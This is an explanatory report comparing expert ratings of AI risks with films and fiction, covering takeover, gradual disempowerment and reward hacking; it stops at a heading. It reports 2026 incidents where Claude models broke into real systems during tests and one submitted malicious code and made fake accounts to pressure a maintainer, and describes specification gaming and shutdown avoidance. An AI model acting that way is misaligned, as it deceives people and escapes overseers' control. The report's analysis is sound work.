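The panel's ranking differs greatly from how often researchers write about each risk. In the 2024 review, MIT CSAIL found unfair discrimination in 63% of the documents, loss of privacy in 61% and unreliable systems in 59%. Competitive dynamics and the loss of a shared reality appeared in 12% each, and AI welfare in 2%. Yet the panel rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, and when the experts picked their three main concerns, the loss of a shared reality came joint fourth. Neither discrimination nor loss of privacy made the top five on either list. A film about two companies racing to build AI would therefore depict a risk that the panel considers among the most severe, though few of the documents discuss it.

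Both measures can be right, because a harm can be common and well documented without being the most destructive. Competitive dynamics is also an unusual entry, because a race does most of its damage by causing other harms. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, who worked on both the repository and the Delphi study, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One panel member revised the scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that it was behind some quite severe harms. The rating therefore probably includes damage that other experts counted under weapons or misalignment.

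The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into three broad categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and crime that uses AI-generated content. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control over AI, and systemic risks are those to the labour market and human autonomy. The report gives human autonomy and loss of control a chapter each, although the Delphi panel put neither loss of agency nor misalignment in its top five.

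*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes several other schemes. One sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Another separates decisive risks (roughly, a single overwhelming event) from accumulative ones (roughly, damage that builds up). The choice of scheme can determine the result of a comparison with films. If every category deserved equal attention, rogue AIs would merit a quarter of all stories under the four-part scheme, but AI pursuing its own goals would merit only about 4% under the repository's 24 categories.

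### Who was on the panel

Panel members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Among those who gave their employer, 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, nine people worked for a leading AI company and 12 worked for a government. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who named a region were in North America or Europe, and two people were in Africa. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no say in the analysis.

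People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a long survey about its dangers. The experts also rated severity only in their own fields, where they may be especially alarmed. Specialists in some fields may be more alarmed than those in others, which would change the ranking as well as raise the scores. The number of raters ranged from 163 for systems that nobody can explain to 34 for environmental harm, so a few pessimists could have moved the environmental score considerably.

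The question about main concerns offers a partial check, because everyone chose from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities also made the top five. These three are therefore the safest choices for a list of what experts fear most. Large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared reality replaced competitive dynamics and false information in the top five. The high rank of competitive dynamics depends on the roughly 68 people who specialise in it. They may understand it better than their colleagues, or they may have chosen the field because it already worried them.

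The order of the top five is uncertain even among the specialists. The 95% confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%). The ratings also date from autumn 2025, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as a snapshot of a rapidly changing field.

### How far experts disagree

The average for AI pursuing its own goals combines opposite views. One panel member expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned model to carry out a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Another doubted that any AI was advanced enough to create its own goals. A third expected many narrow systems, each maximising something like profit or user engagement, to cause a series of smaller harms. The panel disagreed most about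 how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralization.

Forecasters with a record of accurate predictions tend to give extreme outcomes much lower odds than specialists do. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined, since one of those tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths. That is much closer to the war in *The Terminator* than a loss of $100 billion is, so the low estimates may be the better benchmark for films about the destruction of humanity.

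Some prominent researchers are far more worried. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, a behavior known as specification gaming. On this account, a takeover would result from that behavior and would not require a machine to be conscious or hate anyone.

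Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They want to reform institutions and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. The central question is whether a very capable system could take control before institutions had adapted to it, or would first need them to adopt it, trust it and connect it to things that matter. The Delphi panel never rated takeover separately, so its averages do not support either view.

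## Which AI risks does fiction overrepresent?

In *Untold AI* (2018), Noessel, who writes on science fiction and technology, tried to work out which stories about AI nobody was telling. He listed what films and series from *Metropolis* (1927) onwards suggest about AI, listed what AI experts were urging people to do, and matched the two lists.

The first list contains lessons, such as "AI will seek to subjugate us", and one title can contain several. For the second list, Noessel read manifestos by groups concerned with the future of AI and condensed them into demands, such as that AI must be free from bias. He linked each lesson to every demand it illustrated. The subjugation lesson illustrates two demands, that a general AI (one with abilities as broad as a person's) should have goals aligned with ours and that an AI should not do things we don't want.

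Noessel found a match on screen for 22 demands and none for 27. Half of the 22 concern the machine itself, such as the demand that people be able to correct or unplug it without retaliation. Of the nine demands about how people should build AI, two had a match. Noessel also counted 12 lessons that appear only in fiction, although he describes just 11 of them. They include the ideas that AI is evil, spontaneously becomes conscious, wants to be human, and will live among people as a citizen.

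Only some of the 27 misses correspond to risks, such as upheaval in the labour market or decisions by AI that nobody can appeal against. Others are requests to fund AI research, encourage innovation or educate legislators, which films unsurprisingly ignore. The 22 matches are also hard to interpret, because a single title is enough for a match, so a demand that one obscure film illustrates counts the same as one that Hollywood illustrates every year.

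Noessel did the coding alone and describes it as open to debate. Some of it contradicts his notes. He finds no match for the demand to protect AI from people with bad intentions, but he praises *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* (2015) for its story about officials who tamper with a crime-prevention AI. He also finds no match for the demand to build AIs that keep each other in balance, but he credits *Colossus: The Forbin Project* with showing that. When he added two more manifestos, one of which he had helped to write, the number of unmatched demands rose to 29.

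The manifestos reflect experts' worries in the late 2010s, and so does one of Noessel's main assumptions. He set aside questions about the legal status of AI because he thought general AI was a long way off. That assumption has held up poorly, because eight years later general-purpose models carry out long tasks by themselves, and some have broken into real computer systems.

### The 24 risks on screen

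The table compares the Delphi ratings, a newer benchmark than the manifestos, with well-known films and series. The verdicts are this report's own judgement. A risk is "overrepresented" if it drives a far larger share of famous plots than its rating would suggest, "matched" if several widely known titles feature it prominently and experts take it about as seriously, and "sparse" if few or no widely known titles feature it prominently.

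Percentages are the panel's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, unless otherwise noted. Most come from Saeri and colleagues, which includes figures for only some of the risks. The figure for environmental harm comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article about the study in the trade publication PPC Land. A dash in the second column means there is no exact figure, though the panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance even with mitigations. A dash in the third column means no very famous title seems to be mainly about the danger.

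| Risk | Expert rating | Well-known title | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment of groups | — | — | Sparse |
| Exposure to harmful content | — | — | Sparse |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | — | — | Sparse |
| Leaking or guessing private information | — | *Person of Interest* | Matched |
| AI that attackers can break into or manipulate | — | *WarGames* (a teenager dials into a military computer) | Matched |
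| False information spread unintentionally | 12.8% | *WarGames* (a simulated attack looks real) | Sparse |
| Loss of a shared sense of what is true | 21.6% of experts named it a main concern | *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* | Sparse |
| Disinformation, surveillance and propaganda | 22.1% of experts named it a main concern | *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* | Matched |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | *Star Wars: The Phantom Menace* (people command a droid army) | Matched |
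| Fraud and targeted manipulation | — | *Metropolis* (a robot impersonates a woman whom the workers trust) | Sparse |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th of 24 by severity | *Her* | Matched |
| Loss of human agency | 5–10% with mitigations | *WALL-E* | Sparse |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | *Elysium* (robots police the poor for the rich) | Sparse |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 11% with mitigations | — | Sparse |
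| Devaluation of human work and creativity | — | — | Sparse |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | *Tron: Ares* | Sparse |
| Governance failure | 14% | — | Sparse |
| Environmental harm | 17% | — | Sparse |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | *The Terminator* | Overrepresented |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* | Matched |
| Unreliable systems | — | *RoboCop* (a police robot shoots an executive) | Sparse |
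| Systems whose decisions nobody can explain | — | — | Sparse |
| Mistreatment of AI that may be sentient | No usable rating | *Blade Runner* | Overrepresented |
| Multi-agent risks | 5–10% with mitigations | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | Sparse |

Of the five risks that the panel rated most severe, popular fiction covers two and neglects three. The contrast is most striking between misalignment and environmental harm, which experts thought were about equally likely to cause a catastrophe, though few of them rated environmental harm. Most of the best-known AI films have plots about misalignment, but none has a plot about the electricity and materials that AI consumes.

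Whether fiction overrepresents AI weapons is a close call. People who misuse AI are rarely the main danger in the most famous films, but "evil people will use AI for evil" is among the seven most common lessons in Noessel's sample. Both can be true because many stories include a human villain with a robot army alongside a larger threat. The panel's entry also covers malware and biological weapons, which are much rarer on screen than armed robots.

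### Bodies, minds and motives

Many of fiction's exaggerations are about how things go wrong, so they don't have their own rows in a table of risks, which lists only what can go wrong.

Fiction most visibly overrepresents robots. About 74% of the AIs in Noessel's sample are robots, but none of the 24 risks requires one. AI-guided machines do kill people. One member of the Delphi panel estimated that drones enhanced with AI had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. But those drones look nothing like the humanlike robots in films, and armies deploy them. When panel members described AI systems acting on their own, they wrote about software that attacks power grids or seizes computing resources. One member considered the companies that run data centres extremely vulnerable, because an AI that controlled more computing power could use it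 to improve its own abilities.

Fiction also overrepresents sudden consciousness. The idea that AI spontaneously becomes sentient or emotional is the tenth most common lesson in Noessel's sample, and he lists 12 titles that teach it, including *Short Circuit*, *Stealth* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. In *Electric Dreams* (1984), getting champagne on a computer makes it sentient. The Delphi study's definition of misalignment refers to faults that arise in design and training, and doesn't mention consciousness. Such faults include reward hacking and wrongly applying a goal learned in one setting to another.

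The suddenness in these stories is partly realistic, though. One panel member thought that dangerous capabilities are difficult to predict because they emerge as developers build larger systems. But such a capability is a skill, such as finding security holes, and a system could have it without feeling anything.

Hatred of humans is less common on screen than its reputation suggests. Noessel thinks that AI was often simply evil in stories from 1965 to 1985, but that writers have mostly dropped the idea since, apart from the *Terminator* series. Even Skynet has a motive of sorts, because it turns on people when they try to switch it off. HAL puts its mission first, and the autopilot in *WALL-E* follows an old order. These motives are closer to what experts describe. In one panel member's example, an AI with access to laboratory equipment tries to solve a human problem and accidentally creates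 a virus that kills everyone. One lesson in Noessel's sample, that people will be immaterial to AI, summarizes that worry well. Malice is still overrepresented, since experts hardly mention it.

Stories about open war usually need an enemy that the heroes can find, so most films have a single machine villain. The threat ends when someone destroys it or switches it off. Several panel members expected something messier, and two described threats that destroying one machine would not end. One was less concerned about the first very capable AI suddenly taking off than about many systems coordinating faster than people can intervene. The other imagined 100 or 200 linked agents across the United States, Europe and Asia, with nobody knowing what they were doing.

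The idea of a single dangerous machine still has some expert support, however. One expert chose misalignment as a main concern for "classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons". The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned early on that one superintelligent system with the wrong goals could defeat humanity. Films have also done more than most media to show why switching off a capable machine might be hard. HAL kills to avoid being switched off, Skynet starts a war to avoid it, and Colossus makes it impossible. Films overrepresent endings in which people manage to switch the machine off after all.

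AI personhood is the hardest of these cases to judge. Stories about an AI escaping from people make up 30% of Hammele's films, but only 3% of the documents in the MIT repository discuss the treatment of AI that may be sentient. By that measure, fiction gives the subject about ten times as much attention as researchers do. Some of those films use AI to represent children or oppressed people, so the true figure is lower. The gap could also mean that researchers have been slow to take up the subject. One Delphi expert named the neglect of AI welfare among the three risks of most concern and warned that it "could normalize a profound moral catastrophe".

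Another expert, who has published on the topic, thought it far more likely that AI systems would only imitate the signs of consciousness. People might then trust them, form attachments to them, or treat them as responsible for their actions. *Her* and *Ex Machina* work well as stories about this danger, because the man in each film could be taken in even if the machine were not conscious. The judgment that fiction overrepresents conscious machines therefore applies to films in which viewers are meant to accept the machine as a person, and it could change quickly if evidence of machine sentience appeared.

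### Strong and weak stories

Bory and colleagues describe stories about AI consciousness, personhood and war with humanity as strong AI narratives. The term comes from a distinction the philosopher John Searle proposed in 1980. Strong AI would match the whole range of human intellectual abilities, while weak AI performs particular tasks, such as recognising faces. Weak AI narratives deal with existing systems and what they do.

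Both strong and weak narratives appear in fiction and in real life. Bory and colleagues describe Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language in 2022. During long conversations with the chatbot, Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient and wrote to colleagues about it. His account is a strong narrative about a real product. A weak narrative about the same conversations could explain, for example, how an expert can come to believe that a program that predicts text has feelings.

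Bory and colleagues want weak narratives to take a more central place in public debate, arguing that the supposedly weak systems have the greatest consequences for users at present. A chess program can beat every human player without having a humanlike mind, so a story that treats ability as a sign of such a mind will mislead its audience about what these programs do. Most of the risks marked "sparse" in the table, including biased decisions, fraud and worse jobs, would suit weak narratives, so these narratives are much of what is missing.

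Bory and colleagues' distinction between strong and weak AI narratives is less convincing as a guide to what fiction should drop. They wrote in 2024 that all existing AI systems were limited to specific domains and that strong AI was hypothetical, and they put "urgent" in quotation marks when they mentioned existential risk from strong AI. General-purpose models have since made the boundary between weak and strong AI hard to draw. A film about a current model that breaks into a company's network would be a weak narrative because it depicts existing technology, but it would look like a strong one because the machine acts against people without being told to. Their advice to show how a system works is more useful, and a writer can follow it in a story about AI takeover as well as in one about a voice assistant.

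### Is takeover overrepresented?

Critics of AI fiction often object to the takeover plot as a whole. PPC Land complains that the debate has fixated on science-fiction scenarios while slower, structural harms build up. The ratio of attention to concern is a rough test of this claim.

AI threatens society as a whole in 21% of Hammele's films. She assigns each film only one basic story, so the percentages add up to 100 and can serve as shares of attention. A risk's share of concern can be calculated by dividing the panel's figure for its chance of catastrophe by the total for all 24 risks. The eight risks with a known figure under business as usual total about 138 percentage points. Ten others must have at least 10 points each, because 18 of the 24 reached that level, and the remaining six must have at least 5 each. The total is therefore at least 268 points, and misalignment's 17 points are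 at most 6.3% of it. The films' 21% is at least 3.3 times that share.

But a takeover would also require dangerous capabilities. Including the 21.5 points for those raises the possible share of concern to 14.4% and lowers the ratio to about 1.5. Leaving out the 20 films about relationships, which mostly contain no comparable threat, raises the ratio to about 4.8 without dangerous capabilities and 2.1 with them. All four ratios suggest overrepresentation, though the lowest is modest. They also count every film in which AI threatens society as a takeover film, which exaggerates takeover's share of attention.

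These calculations treat all catastrophes as equally bad, which is a serious weakness when one of them could cause human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. With about eight billion people alive, that is 240 million expected deaths, more than a thousand times the 210,000 expected from a 21% chance of an attack that kills one million people. The comparison is crude, because the first estimate covers a century and the second five years, and an attack with AI-designed weapons could kill far more than a million. But with a gap this large, someone who ranked risks by expected deaths would probably want more films about AI takeover.

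So the common complaint is correct if each kind of risk deserves attention in proportion to its chance of causing a catastrophe, which is the rule behind the table's verdict. If attention should also reflect how many people could die, the complaint is wrong, or at least unproven. Either way, the complaint applies much more strongly to the causes films typically give for a takeover than to takeover itself.

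### The break-ins of 2026

Four recent incidents make it easier to separate the danger from its causes. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

In a separate incident involving deception, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. This happened in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute reports that no harm resulted. The model's cybersecurity safeguards were switched off for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how the model behaves for ordinary customers.

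Films were right that an AI could act against people's interests and deceive them. Models did both while pursuing tasks that people had given them, and neither required a robot body, hatred of humanity or a sudden awakening. Of the famous films, *WarGames* comes closest, because its computer keeps playing a game whether or not the missiles are real. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which puts its mission ahead of its crew, is also a fair match.

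*The Terminator* came eighth when Noessel ranked the titles in his sample by how well they fit the science. He added one point for each lesson that matched an expert demand, subtracted five for each myth, and multiplied the result by the title's score from critics. The film did well because it shows why people should be able to shut a machine down, and why its goals need to include human welfare. Those lessons hold up even though the film's machines are humanoid soldiers in a war of extermination. The incidents of 2026 show that an AI can overstep a limit its makers care about while doing what it treats as its job, but not that a war like the film's is likely, since breaking into a computer to finish a test is far from taking control of a country.

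## Does fiction show people losing control gradually?

People could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through many separate decisions, most of them sensible at the time, to let AI do things that people used to do.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. The Delphi panel put loss of human agency, the closest of the 24 risks to gradual loss of control, at 5–10% with mitigations. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to highly capable AI in a way that ends in human extinction.

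### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people's work and cooperation, so a government or company can't ruin its people without ruining itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

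In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that the machines couldn't do. If AI could do nearly all mental work, workers would have nowhere to move to. They would lose their jobs and, more importantly for this argument, the influence that came with being needed.

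People can lose control gradually without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and it may go out of business. A student who expects AI to do a job within five years has little reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and a stronger reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas that compete to spread. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas among themselves. AI can also supply endless patience and affection, which people often can't get from each other, so many people will probably turn to AI for them.

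Governments need taxes, and they need soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. An automated security force would remove that check and might let a government stop a protest before it started. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

The last step is that one system may not rescue another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how people who hear about the economic problem tend to expect the state to solve it, and when they hear about the state's problem, they expect democratic culture to solve that. Each answer is reasonable, but the economy, the state and culture are all losing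 their need for people at the same time.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

### A state that stops needing its workers

An invented example shows how workers might lose bargaining power. A state has a yearly budget of 100 units, 70 of them from taxes on wages. Workers demand better hospitals, which would cost 15 units, and half of them threaten to strike for a year. The strike would cost the government 35 units in lost tax, so paying for the hospitals is cheaper.

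AI then takes over most of the work. Taxes on wages fall to 20 units, and taxes on AI companies supply the other 80. The same strike would now cost the government only 10 units, so it saves money by refusing. Making refusal more expensive than the hospitals would now take a strike by more than three quarters of the workers, up from just over a fifth.

The government also has less reason to help workers without being asked. A training scheme that costs 5 units and raises wages by 10% used to bring in 7 units of extra tax, but it now brings in 2 and loses money. The AI companies have gained the bargaining power that workers lost, because they pay for 80% of the budget and can threaten to leave.

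The example leaves out elections, which could still force the government to build the hospitals. It also assumes a fixed budget, although AI might make the state so rich that 15 units would hardly matter. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy, so a state with another source of income doesn't have to neglect its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work.

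### Five stories that come close

The table tests five candidate stories against the main steps. "Partly" means that the step is in the background or incomplete.

| Story | Machines take over people's work | Competition drives the change | Culture comes to depend on machines | The state stops needing its citizens | People can't undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* (1909) | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
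| *With Folded Hands* (1947) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| *WALL-E* (2008) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Her* (2013) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |

Of the five, E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* best shows people losing control gradually. People live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. When the authorities abolish the breathing masks that people need to visit the surface, almost nobody minds. A Central Committee announces such changes, but Forster writes that it only yields to "some invincible pressure" whose origin nobody knows. No one understands the whole Machine, including the workers, who each know a small part of it.

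Forster also does a good job of showing how complaints achieve nothing. Vashti, a lecturer, hears gasping sounds in her music and complains to the repair committee. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the repair committee. After a while, she comes to think of the gasps as part of the tune.

But Forster's Machine still needs people to maintain it, and it breaks down because they have forgotten how. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the systems could keep working very well without people, and for purposes that have little to do with them. Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops*, a review of the story, also points out that Forster never explains how society reached this point. He blames the desire for comfort in a few lines, but the story has no rival companies or countries pushing society in that direction.

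In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, people lose control partly through commercial competition. The main character, Underhill, sells household robots in a small town until a new company ruins his business with far better ones, called humanoids. The humanoids charge no fee, but customers must sign over their property. They then forbid most activities because someone might get hurt, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries and fails to destroy the central machine that directs them.

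Early in Williamson's story, each customer makes an understandable choice, and by the end nobody can reverse it. But the takeover lasts weeks rather than decades, and it happens because one set of machines follows one order too zealously. The humanoids also care too much about people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear institutions that have no reason to care about people.

In Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict*, four great computers manage the world economy in 2052. Their apparent mistakes harm members of a movement that opposes them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the computers are making these mistakes on purpose, to protect their own position and so protect humanity. The elected head of the world government keeps his office but can do nothing to stop them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar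 end state, in which humans keep "voting rights and formal authority" but real power has moved elsewhere.

Asimov leaves open whether this is bad. The computers harm only a few people, and only slightly, and Calvin argues that humanity was always at the mercy of economic forces it didn't understand. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that those earlier forces depended on human workers and consumers, which limited how far they could drift from what people wanted.

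The 2004 film *I, Robot* borrows a good deal from this story, but it replaces the quiet loss of control with an uprising in which the central computer takes power by force.

*WALL-E* is the best-known story about dependence on machines. Its people live on a spaceship, travel in floating chairs, stare at screens and can barely stand. BBC's *AI threats* reports that in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, used the film to illustrate enfeeblement, in which humanity becomes completely dependent on machines. When the publisher HiLoBooks put Forster's story online in 2015, it credited him with predicting "a WALL-E-type dystopia". People who write about this kind of dependence, at least, already use the film to describe it.

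*WALL-E* is much less useful for showing how people lose control. The passengers have already declined by the time the film starts, and a single giant company has replaced both the market and the government, so viewers see neither competition nor a government coming to neglect its citizens. The decline is also reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. After centuries in which the machines did everything, the ship's captain stands up and switches off the autopilot.

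*Her* covers only part of the cultural step, but covers that part well. Some of the hero's friends accept his relationship with his operating system, and other people have similar ones. Kulveit and colleagues list the fading stigma around such relationships among the changes that could give AI more influence over culture. But the film contains almost nothing about government, its hero still has a job, and the AI systems end the relationships by leaving. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, separates the disempowerment of individual users from the structural kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and *Her* is at most about the individual kind.

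None of the five works depicts a government that has less reason to look after its citizens because it no longer needs their taxes or military service. The invented example describes this step, which is probably the hardest one to see from a single character's point of view.

### The films and series of 2025 and 2026

None of the five recent films described earlier (*Companion*, *The Final Reckoning*, *M3GAN 2.0*, *Tron: Ares* and *Mercy*) shows the full process of people gradually losing control. *Mercy* comes closest, but its AI court is already running when the story begins, and the film covers a single trial. The series *Alien: Earth* (2025) likewise begins after corporations have taken over governing the planet, and those corporations still employ human crews.

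In a 2024 analysis, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ found that *Atlas* and *The Creator* both followed the familiar plot in which AI tries to seize control of the world.

A much smaller production, *Imminent*, does describe the process from start to finish. This undated short film, on the website of the AI video company Higgsfield, covers vanishing jobs, government by algorithm and digital assistants that replace human company, all without a catastrophe. A voiceover explains these changes over ordinary scenes, so the film is closer to an illustrated essay than a drama, and few people will have heard of it. Other obscure films may have done the same, and a long-running series would have more room to show the whole process.

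### Would people let it happen?

Some researchers doubt that people will lose control gradually. If they are right, films can hardly be blamed for leaving it out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that workers would lose their wages, but people would still own the companies and the computers, so the profits would go to them. He also argues that competition gives an owner no reason to let an AI keep what it earns.

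Davidson guesses that, if developers learn to make AI reliably do what people want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. A few people would then be immensely powerful, rather than all of humanity being powerless.

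Defenders of the scenario reply that a person can own something on paper without controlling it. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it spends them. The example is weaker than it looks, because British kings lost power partly by force. One was executed and another deposed before their successors gave way. The dispute changes little for the workers in the invented example, because the government can ignore a strike whether a few owners or nobody controls the AI companies.

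Davidson also thinks a slow problem leaves time to respond. An AI coup might be over before anyone understood it, whereas people could study gradual disempowerment as it unfolded and use AI to help stop it. Kulveit doubts that this AI would serve the public, since powerful companies and governments would have built it, and weaker AI would already have changed those institutions' goals.

Handing decisions to AI does not necessarily mean losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Patients do something like this when they trust a surgeon but can still refuse the operation. Control depends on whether people can take a decision back, and much of what looks alarming in *WALL-E* or *Her* would be harmless if they could.

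In the most thorough critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers who don't resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide gradual loss of control is unlikely, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and AI will spread unevenly. Fear of advanced AI could change society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, which is the "social singularity" of the title.

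Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss revolt, and expect automated surveillance and policing to make it harder. They also worry that countries which hold back will fall behind, leaving the strongest economies where citizens have the least say. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The critique is convincing against a smooth and uniform decline, but it doesn't show that the resisters would win. Their chances probably depend on timing. In the invented example, the strike works while wages still pay for most of the budget and fails afterwards.

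Fiction writers mostly agree with Jedlička that people would resist. Forster mentions a Great Rebellion, Williamson's inventor tries to destroy his own creation, and Asimov describes an anti-machine movement. All three attempts fail. The rebellion succeeds in *WALL-E*, which has had a far larger audience than any of these stories.

### Which kind of gap this is

Some stories do depict gradual disempowerment. *With Folded Hands* shows competition, voluntary surrender and the lack of a way back, and *The Machine Stops* shows the drift and the useless complaints. Few people outside science fiction know either story well enough for a speaker to make the argument just by naming it. The process as a whole is therefore missing mainly from well-known fiction, but the step in which the state stops needing its citizens seems to be missing from lesser-known stories too.

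*WALL-E* shows the end state of a gradual loss of control. Millions of people have seen it, but many remember it as a film about rubbish, overconsumption or two robots in love. The Center for AI Safety had to point out the connection to AI risk.

Researchers haven't told the story in much detail either. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios, and Davidson couldn't see from the paper how, in practice, today's presidents and chief executives would lose their power. Kulveit notices that listeners often turn the argument into "some other well known story". He means other researchers' scenarios, but a public that knows *The Terminator* much better than Williamson's humanoids could easily do the same with films.

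## Does fiction show AI that exploits a badly specified goal?

Developers who train an AI system want some outcome, V, but often can't measure it directly, so they reward a measurable proxy, R, and hope that the two rise together. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as using user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing automatic tests as a proxy for working software.

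Training searches for behaviour that earns a high reward (R). How well that behaviour serves the designers' goal (V) affects the search only through R. If some behaviour earns a high R but a low V, a thorough search will tend to find it. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

### A boat that never finishes the race

Suppose designers train an AI to drive a boat in a race that lasts 120 seconds. Completing the course takes nearly all of that time and earns 150 points. The designers also place targets worth 10 points each along the route to encourage the boat to keep moving. At one spot, a target reappears every 4 seconds. A boat that circles there hits it 30 times and earns 300 points, so the highest-scoring boat never finishes.

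A weak learner might never discover that spot and would finish the race as intended, but a better learner finds it, so improving the search makes the outcome worse. Raising the prize for finishing to 400 points would fix this race. But if the designers later doubled its length to 240 seconds, circling would earn 600 points and the fault would return.

A more reliable fix is to reward progress. The designers give every position on the course a number that rises towards the finish, add points when the boat's number goes up and subtract the same points when it goes down. A full circle returns the boat to its starting number, so it earns no points overall. Researchers call such bonuses potential-based, and DeepMind (2020) warns that other bonuses for intermediate steps can change which behaviour scores best. The method suits a racecourse because progress along it is easy to measure, but nobody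 has a similar measure for good medical advice.

The toy race simplifies a real case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an AI to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets rather than for moving around the course. They had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

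OpenAI suggested that human feedback might have prevented this. Feedback has weaknesses too, because a person's approval is also a stand-in for what they want. In another early experiment that Rogero describes, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. It learned to hover in front of the ball instead, which looked like a successful grab to the person judging it.

### Cheating by language models

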